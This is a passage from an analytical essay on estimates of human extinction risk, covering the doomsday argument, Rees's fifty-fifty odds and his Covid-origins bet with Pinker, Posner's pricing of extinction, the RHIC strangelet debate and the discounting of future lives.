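The philosopher Mark Greenberg, reviewing Leslie's book in the London Review of Books, argues that we can't treat ourselves as a random draw. If an urn holds either 10 or 100 numbered balls, drawing number 3 is evidence that the urn holds only 10. But if balls 11 to 100 are so heavy that they always sink out of reach, number 3 is equally likely either way, so drawing it isn't evidence for either total. Likewise, nobody picked us by a method that gave future people a chance, because anyone who considers the argument today has to be alive today.

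Leslie's defence is that if everyone bet on living fairly close to the end, more people would win than lose. Greenberg replies that the share of a population to which something happens need not be any one person's probability of it. For example, a larger share of Floridians than of Georgians could die each year even if Florida were safer at every age, because Florida's population is older.

Greenberg has a second objection. Suppose the smaller urn holds any ten of the hundred balls instead of the first ten. Drawing number 3 is then no evidence for the smaller urn, because number 3 might not have been in it. Similarly, if you could have been any of the 200 trillion people, you would probably never have existed under doom soon. If you were instead bound to be among the first 200 billion whatever happened later, your early birth is no surprise under doom delayed. Greenberg concludes that in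 both cases your early birth doesn't make doom soon more likely.

He also argues that people at any date could have reasoned as Leslie does, so no observation could count against doom soon, and therefore none can count for it. This objection works if each generation redefines "soon" for itself, but it fails if doom soon means a fixed total of 200 billion people, because anyone born after that would know it was false.

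Leslie answers that the only probability that matters is that of finding oneself in the twentieth century, given that one was born human. He finds it absurd that anyone's chance of being born should rise with the number of humans. Greenberg thinks this absurdity follows from Leslie's own assumption that we could have had any place in the order of human births.

Other critics accept it and make it a rule, the self-indication assumption. On this rule, your existence favours possibilities with more observers, in proportion to their number. Doom delayed began as a 19 to 1 favourite and has a thousand times as many people, so the odds in its favour rise to 19,000 to 1. Your early place in the order then divides them by a thousand, bringing them back to 19 to 1. The chance of doom soon is 5 per cent again, and the two steps cancel whatever totals one chooses.

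Bostrom replies with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to do an experiment to decide between them when the philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as probable. Hardly anyone thinks the philosopher is right. But rejecting the rule has strange results too. In another of Bostrom's stories, Adam and Eve know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. By the reasoning of the doomsday argument, they can be almost certain that Eve won't conceive, because they would be very unlikely to find themselves the first two of billions of humans.

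The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in 2021 that we should usually match our beliefs to the objective chances when we know them, and that a careful version of this principle removes the doomsday shift. This goes further than Leslie's concession about an undetermined future. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), Leslie admits that how to apply Carter's reasoning is controversial, but still thinks it safe to conclude that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high". That conclusion is safe only if the self-indication assumption is wrong. Anyone who accepts the assumption has to return to the survey of dangers and a guess of 5 per cent.

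### Fifty-fifty

Rees's best-known number sounds gloomier than either of Leslie's. In *Our Final Century*, he worried that technology would spread destructive power to far more people. In the twentieth century, only a handful of leaders could have started a nuclear war. Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagines millions of people each with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one irrational act or mistake "could do us all in". He thought engineered viruses and attacks on computer networks might give ordinary citizens something like this power. One person with the mindset of a computer-virus writer would be enough, even without a terrorist organisation.

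The risk rises with the number of people able to cause a disaster. If a hundred people could cause one, and each had one chance in a million of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk would be one in ten thousand. With a million such people, it would be 63 per cent.

Rees doubts that the world could ever reach this extreme, because it would be too unstable, like a very tall house of cards. Well before then, he expects millions of people to be able to cause events as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of his day. If everyone knew that nobody could prevent the next one, society might decay and regress. He therefore describes a collapse of society in more detail than any other outcome.

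Machines get less attention. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, lists super-intelligent robots among the book's threats but says that "bio-error or bio-terror" alarm Rees most. In Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an interview fifteen years after the book, Rees names AI among the technologies that a small group could misuse. He also expects the descendants of a few pioneers on Mars to become a new species, probably an electronic one. He would welcome their dominance if they were conscious but find it bleak otherwise, and Leslie had raised the same question of consciousness about computers.

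Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes Rees's estimate that "our present civilisation on earth" has at best an even chance of lasting out the century. The subtitle of the edition Tickell reviewed, "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", refers instead to the survival of humanity. Grayling, in *Apocalypse Now*, reports that humankind has only about a 50 per cent chance of surviving the century, but adds "at least without one or more major catastrophes", which changes the meaning considerably. Undark's interviewer recalls that Rees gave humanity a marginal chance of survival.

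Rees has corrected this more than once. "I mean odds of survival of civilization," he says in Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the book, and he thinks it unlikely that everyone will be wiped out. He gives a 50 per cent chance of a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. This is a milder claim than the sentence in the book, because a civilisation can survive such a setback. He never says how likely extinction is, so we can't compare his figure with Leslie's 40 per cent to tell who was more pessimistic.

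Beard and Torres judge that Rees's estimate has little scientific value, and Turney calls it "pretty much guesswork". They seem right, because Rees does not derive it from the separate dangers, and the century will happen only once, so its outcome won't show whether the odds were right. Tickell, a former diplomat, was more hopeful because he had more faith in human ingenuity, but that faith is no easier to check than Rees's estimate.

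### The bet

In 2002 Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that a single case of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Turney gives his stake as $1,000 and says the bet was about a million deaths, but the terms also counted people who needed hospital treatment. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017. The stake was then $400, with the winnings going to charity, according to *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together.

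Pinker argued that people find a disaster probable when they can easily imagine it, and that they see pessimists as serious and optimists as naive. He added that no such disaster had ever happened. A cult in Oregon had poisoned 751 people without killing any, and the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five. He also argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug. Rees replied that a long run of small gains can end in one sudden loss, and that the worst possible loss was getting bigger.

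Pinker's point about skill is a good answer to the fear that a million people could each cause a catastrophe. If only one in a thousand of them could make the weapon, the yearly risk in the example above would fall from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent. His point is a much weaker answer to bioerror, because people who work with dangerous viruses in laboratories already have the skill and could cause a disaster by accident.

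Covid-19 then caused about 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology and put off settling the bet.

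In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a test. The science writer Matt Ridley reports in the Spectator's *Wuhan wager* that Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of eleven had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley, who believes there was a leak, complains that most of the agencies had expressed no view and that the Chinese one would never blame a Chinese laboratory. The test therefore measured what agencies were willing to say in public as much as what had happened in Wuhan. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory leak, and Pinker put the chance of one at 0.6. Both men now leaned towards a leak, which would mean Rees deserved to win, but they expected Pinker to win the bet.

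In *Betting men*, a letter published about two weeks before the deadline, Pinker (2024) already refers to "my winning the bet" and says that this does not resolve the scientific question. That question is still unresolved. A WHO advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the weight of the evidence suggested an animal origin, but it kept the question open because China had not shared everything the group had asked for. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that virologists who study the origins of pandemics mostly favour an animal origin, while some American intelligence agencies lean towards a leak with low to moderate confidence. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, still favoured a natural origin in a 2026 poll at about the same rate as two years before, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*.

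The two sides also disagree about what the evidence implies. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, uses the kind of reasoning Leslie used and finds odds strongly in favour of a research-related origin. His evidence includes the city of the first outbreak, the lack of a known animal host and two features of the virus's genetic sequence. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist, relies on the clustering of the earliest known cases around a market in Wuhan. He told NPR that if the virus had come from a laboratory, the chance of such clustering would be one in 10,000.

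Proof that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory would show that Rees was right to fear that one mistake could kill millions of people. It would give much less support to his fifty-fifty odds of civilisation surviving the century, because civilisation survived Covid-19 even though the disease killed far more than a million people.

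## How much to do against a small chance of extinction

Someone who accepted Rees's fifty-fifty odds would still have to decide how much money, comfort or freedom to give up to improve them. Schell thought any sacrifice was justified to remove the risk of extinction. He admitted that a nuclear war might leave survivors, but wrote that "the stake is, humanly speaking, infinite, and a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that we have no right to gamble, and should act as though we knew that using the weapons would end the species.

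If the loss is infinite, a 1 per cent chance of it is as bad as a 2 per cent chance, so halving the danger achieves nothing. Disarmament would then be no better than an arms race, because it also carries some risk, if only that both sides would rearm once fighting broke out. If every policy carries some chance of extinction, every policy is infinitely bad, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one to another.

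Schell's practical rule is easier to use than his mathematics. He asks us to assume that a nuclear war would kill everyone, so that we can simply prefer whatever makes war less likely. But the rule can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of war and a 20 per cent chance that a war would cause extinction, so the overall risk of extinction is 2 per cent. Deep cuts in the arsenals might reduce the second figure to 1 per cent but raise the chance of war to 11 per cent, because leaders would fear war less. The risk of extinction would fall to about 0.1 per cent, yet Schell's rule would require us to reject the cuts.

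These problems disappear if the stake is finite but very large, and small chances would still matter. Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it may be sensible to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million. Small chances also add up. If a hundred reactors each had a hundred parts, and each part had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there would be a catastrophe about every hundred days.

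Parfit's billion-year future would contain about 70 million billion lives, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing it is an expected loss of 70 billion lives. That is an enormous reason to act, but it is finite. A 2 per cent risk is therefore twice as bad as a 1 per cent risk, and a government can weigh either against the dangers of the alternatives. Schell was right that a small chance of extinction can matter more than a large chance of something milder, but he was wrong to treat that chance as a certainty.

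### Six hundred trillion dollars

Posner gave extinction a finite price. He restated his method in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). To put a money value on lives, economists look at what people pay to avoid small dangers. If each of 100,000 people would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. This is the median estimate for American workers in their prime. (It is not what any of them would accept in exchange for certain death.)

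Posner puts the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. Valuing the six billion people then alive at $7 million each would give $42 quadrillion, seventy times more. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) long review of Posner's book, explains this figure. Posner doubles the six billion deaths to allow for future lives, then multiplies by $50,000 per life. He uses such a low value because he cuts the value of a life about a hundredfold whenever the chance of death is below one in a million.

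Posner's reason is that people pay less attention to risks as they become more remote. As Hemel explains in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, most people would want a fortune to play Russian roulette but might accept a tiny risk for nothing, because they can't grasp such a small probability. The philosopher Peter Singer called this reasoning "bizarre". Parson also rejects it, and points out that people often overestimate tiny risks when the danger is unfamiliar or dreadful. And if people ignore a risk because they can't grasp it, that seems a poor reason for a government to value their lives less.

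The cut also leads to the absurd result that, on Posner's figures, killing a quarter of humanity is five times as costly as killing everyone. He puts the cost of an asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, because he considers that strike likely enough to value each life at $2 million.

Posner defends the $600 trillion figure as extremely conservative, meaning that he chose a low number to make his own case for precautions harder. The defence is fair when he argues for doing more, and Parson agrees that a normal value of life would only strengthen those conclusions. But a deliberately low figure is useless for comparing extinction with smaller disasters. The reviewer for Mises Daily objected to pricing humanity at all, and thought Posner had unintentionally shown that his own school of economics leads to absurd conclusions.

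### What a budget implies

For many dangers, nobody knows the probability. In these cases Posner calculates the probability implied by current spending, dividing what the government spends each year on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost. If it spends $1 billion a year to prevent a loss of $100 billion, it is acting as if the yearly chance were 1 per cent. If the real chance seems much higher, the government may be spending too little.

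Posner concentrates on four dangers: asteroids, particle accelerators, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. The table applies his method to all but accelerators; the government was spending almost nothing on their dangers. The last column gives astronomers' estimates for asteroids and Parson's rough guesses for the other two.

| Danger | Yearly US spending | Loss | Implied yearly chance | Estimated yearly chance |
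|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that kills everyone | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | About 1 in 75 million |
| Asteroid that kills 1.5 billion | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Abrupt climate change | $1.7 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000 |
| Biological attack that kills 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |

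Posner worried less about gradual warming than about abrupt warming, because he expected cheap clean energy to arrive in time. He used "abrupt warming" to mean something like the rise of 14 degrees Fahrenheit over about a decade some 11,000 years ago. He assumed that such warming would permanently cost a fifth of national output, a loss far short of extinction. His book gives the implied chance as 1 in 388,000, and Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* repeats the figure. Parson found that Posner had made an arithmetic error and was off by a factor of ten.

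As Posner himself says, the implied chance is only a clue, because a danger may be large even if further spending would do nothing to reduce it. Parson makes this precise by supposing that yearly spending *E* lowers the probability *P* of a loss *L* according to the formula *P* = *kE*⁻ᵃ. The best policy minimizes the total of spending and expected loss, *E* + *PL*, which happens when *E*/*L* = *aP*. Posner's method takes *E*/*L* to be *P* itself, so it is exactly right only when *a* is 1, which means that doubling the spending halves the danger. If doubling the spending reduced the danger by only 7 per cent, *a* would be about 0.1, and the government should spend a tenth of the expected loss.

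It is also unclear which spending to count. Reason objects that the $2 billion for biodefence leaves out intelligence work, military action against terrorists and ordinary medical research. Its writer guesses that, with everything counted, Americans already pay for protection against a yearly chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and that much spending is much harder to call too little.

Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people judge risks, raises a more basic difficulty in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He asks how Posner can say that governments neglect a danger nobody can measure. There is a good answer for asteroids, because astronomers can count them. The estimated chance of the smaller strike is 3,000 times the implied one, so Posner's conclusion would hold even if he were wrong about the price by a factor of a thousand. For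 bioterrorism, Posner has only his impression that 1 in 500,000 is too low.

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that even if preventing each catastrophe is worth its cost on its own, preventing all of them may not be. In an extreme case, if ten dangers each justified giving up 12 per cent of national income, dealing with all ten would take more than the whole of it.

### The strangelet

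In 2000 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began smashing gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains strange quarks. If the collider made a stable, negatively charged strangelet, the strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had turned the Earth into a ball about a hundred metres across.

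Two groups of physicists had calculated upper limits for the probability. Arnon Dar and his colleagues put it at no more than 1 in 50 million over the collider's planned ten years. Brookhaven's own committee offered several limits, including 1 in 500,000. Posner takes a value between these, 1 in 10 million a year, which he admits is a guess. Multiplying this by $600 trillion gives an expected loss of $60 million a year.

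The collider cost $600 million to build, or about $70 million a year when spread over ten years at 3 per cent interest, and $130 million a year to run. Posner makes what he calls a "wild guess" that its discoveries are worth $250 million a year. That leaves a net benefit of $50 million a year before counting the risk of a strangelet disaster. Including that risk turns the benefit into a loss of $10 million a year, so the collider should not run.

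Small changes reverse this result. If the discoveries were worth 5 per cent more, the collider would pass. It would also pass easily with Dar's limit, which reduces the expected loss to $1.2 million a year. If each life were valued at $2 million instead of $50,000, the expected loss would be $2.4 billion a year and the collider would fail. Someone with a person-affecting view would not double the deaths to account for future people, so the expected loss would be $30 million a year and the collider would pass.

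Posner argues in his defence that the true benefits may be close to zero, since the research mainly satisfies physicists' curiosity, and taxpayers need not pay for that if it carries even a slight risk to everyone. Rosen (2004), in *Risky Business*, questions the point of elaborate calculations from arbitrary figures. Posner had suggested that Congress could instead hear the odds of disaster and the value of the research lost by closing the collider, and decide for itself. That seems a better use of the numbers than calculating a final sum. Parson thinks the sum is useful for making people ask what the research is worth, but that the real choice is between caution and the pursuit of knowledge, which we can't settle with prices.

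Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, bases his objection on expected deaths rather than prices. Dar's group had called its limit of 2 in 100 million "safe and stringent", but with six billion people alive, that limit allows 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. Since people normally dislike risk, he argues that an equivalent gamble with everyone's lives is at least as bad. The Brookhaven committee's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths. The committee first said that a limit of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped the phrase after Kent complained.

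Kent compares these limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which accept at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that would typically kill fewer than ten people. He applies the same standard to the whole world population and gets a yearly limit of 1 in a million billion. If future lives count as well, he makes the limit ten million times stricter.

The physicists reply that an upper limit on the risk is not an estimate of it. They think the risk is zero, because theory gives good reasons to doubt that strange matter is stable, that strangelets could be negatively charged, and that this collider could make them. Cosmic rays have also been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and astronomers do not see stars turning into strange matter. Posner answers that a cosmic ray scatters the nuclei it hits on the Moon, which makes them less likely to clump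 together than nuclei that collide head-on. The Harvard physicists whom Hemel consulted were not persuaded, and one called the risk "for all intents and purposes, zero".

Kent accepts that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He criticises the claim that the astronomical evidence is reassuring enough without the theory. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the theory is wrong, and Dar's limit holds in that case, the 120 expected deaths fall to about one-hundredth of a death. Kent warns against simply multiplying the two figures, because the astronomical limits depend on some of the same theory. Even so, the case for the collider was much better than it looks from the figure of 120.

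The collider's safe running since 2000 adds very little to that case. If Posner's guess were right, the chance of twenty years without a disaster would still be 99.9998 per cent.

### Who should decide

Posner proposed a "science court" of experts to review dangerous government research, and a federal board that could forbid any project posing an "undue risk" to human survival. He also suggested an international environmental agency under the United Nations, taxes on emissions, more money for tracking asteroids, and wider police powers against bioterrorism. Stone notes in *Anti-Prognostication* (2005) that Posner offered these ideas for discussion, not immediate adoption.

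Rosen accuses Posner of contempt for democratic politics. People disagree about risks partly because they care about different things, such as the size of a disaster or whether it would harm children, and Rosen thinks only political negotiation can settle these disagreements. Fischhoff suspects that scientists would favour a court in which they judged their own disputes by their own methods. In *Catastrophe*, a review on an investor's blog, Peter (2005) makes a similar prediction and says that special interests had come to dominate the American court for patent appeals.

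Posner also argued that "social control of science cannot be left to the scientists." But he doubted that the public would do better, because many of these dangers are "too weird for most people to take seriously," as he said in a talk reported in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005). He therefore wanted experts who understood the research and had nothing to gain from it. Kent did too, and he also wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment.

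Posner's book discusses intelligent machines, but not as one of its four main cases. He imagines superintelligent robots that "may kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". According to Parson, Posner set them aside because they would need decades of further scientific progress. This disappointed Peter, who guessed that a lawyer and economist had little to offer on what looked like an engineering problem.

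Posner was unimpressed by the hope that technology would turn people into nearly immortal "near-gods". In *Catastrophe* (2004), he suggests that this change might itself be a form of extinction, since we think of early hominids as having died out rather than as having become us.

### A billion years at a discount

By doubling the deaths, Posner adds six billion future lives to his price. Parfit's billion-year future would contain about twelve million times as many.

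A social discount rate of 1 per cent would give nearly the same number as the doubling, though the doubling looks arbitrary. A social discount rate is the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits count for less than present ones. Posner explains in the Bostrom and Cirkovic volume that at a rate *r*, a dollar a year for ever is worth 1/*r* dollars today. At 4 per cent that is $25, the same as counting the next 25 years in full and ignoring everything later. At 1 per cent it is $100, or a hundred years. At 70 million births a year, seven billion people would be born in that time.

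Posner finds the choice of discount rate "baffling", but he does not think people stop caring about the future after a century. He says we are grateful that the Romans did not exterminate the human race when their empire was about to collapse. He suggests that a negative rate might be appropriate for some disasters, because they would leave future people poorer than us.

Parfit argues against discounting the future in Appendix F of *Reasons and Persons*. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, he notes, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He thinks the usual arguments for discounting are about other things that tend to go with distance in time. For example, predictions about the distant future are often less reliable, but that is a reason to discount unreliable predictions, and predictions don't become unreliable at a fixed yearly rate. If our successors are richer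 than us, an extra dollar may do them less good, but this doesn't make their deaths matter less.

Economists also argue that money invested today will grow, so a smaller sum now can pay for a larger loss later. Parfit replies that this makes it cheaper to compensate people in the future but does not make their injuries less important. Lives, unlike money, also cannot be reinvested. Some people say that we owe more to our own children than to distant descendants. Parfit partly agrees, but denies that this allows us to seriously harm strangers. A government that expected its nuclear tests to kill people could not justify moving the tests to the Indian Ocean on the grounds that foreigners count for less.

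A defender of discounting can reply that without it, people alive today could have to make almost unlimited sacrifices for future generations. Parfit would rather say directly that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount. This is more honest than pretending that later deaths matter less, but it leaves open how large the sacrifice should be.

Under his arguments, we can still discount future lives for the chance that they will never exist. If humanity runs a one in a thousand risk of extinction every year, it can expect about a thousand more years and 70 billion more births. Adding the six billion people alive in 2004 and valuing each life at $50,000 as before puts the price of extinction at $3.8 quadrillion. The expected loss from the collider rises to $380 million a year, and the collider fails the cost-benefit test even if its discoveries are worth twice what Posner guessed.

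If we count the whole billion years, even Dar's limit of 1 in 500 million a year gives an expected loss of $7 trillion a year, and no experiment with the slightest risk could pass. Kent points out that research also has a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many future lives, which counts in its favor. The decision would then depend on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody knows how to estimate either.
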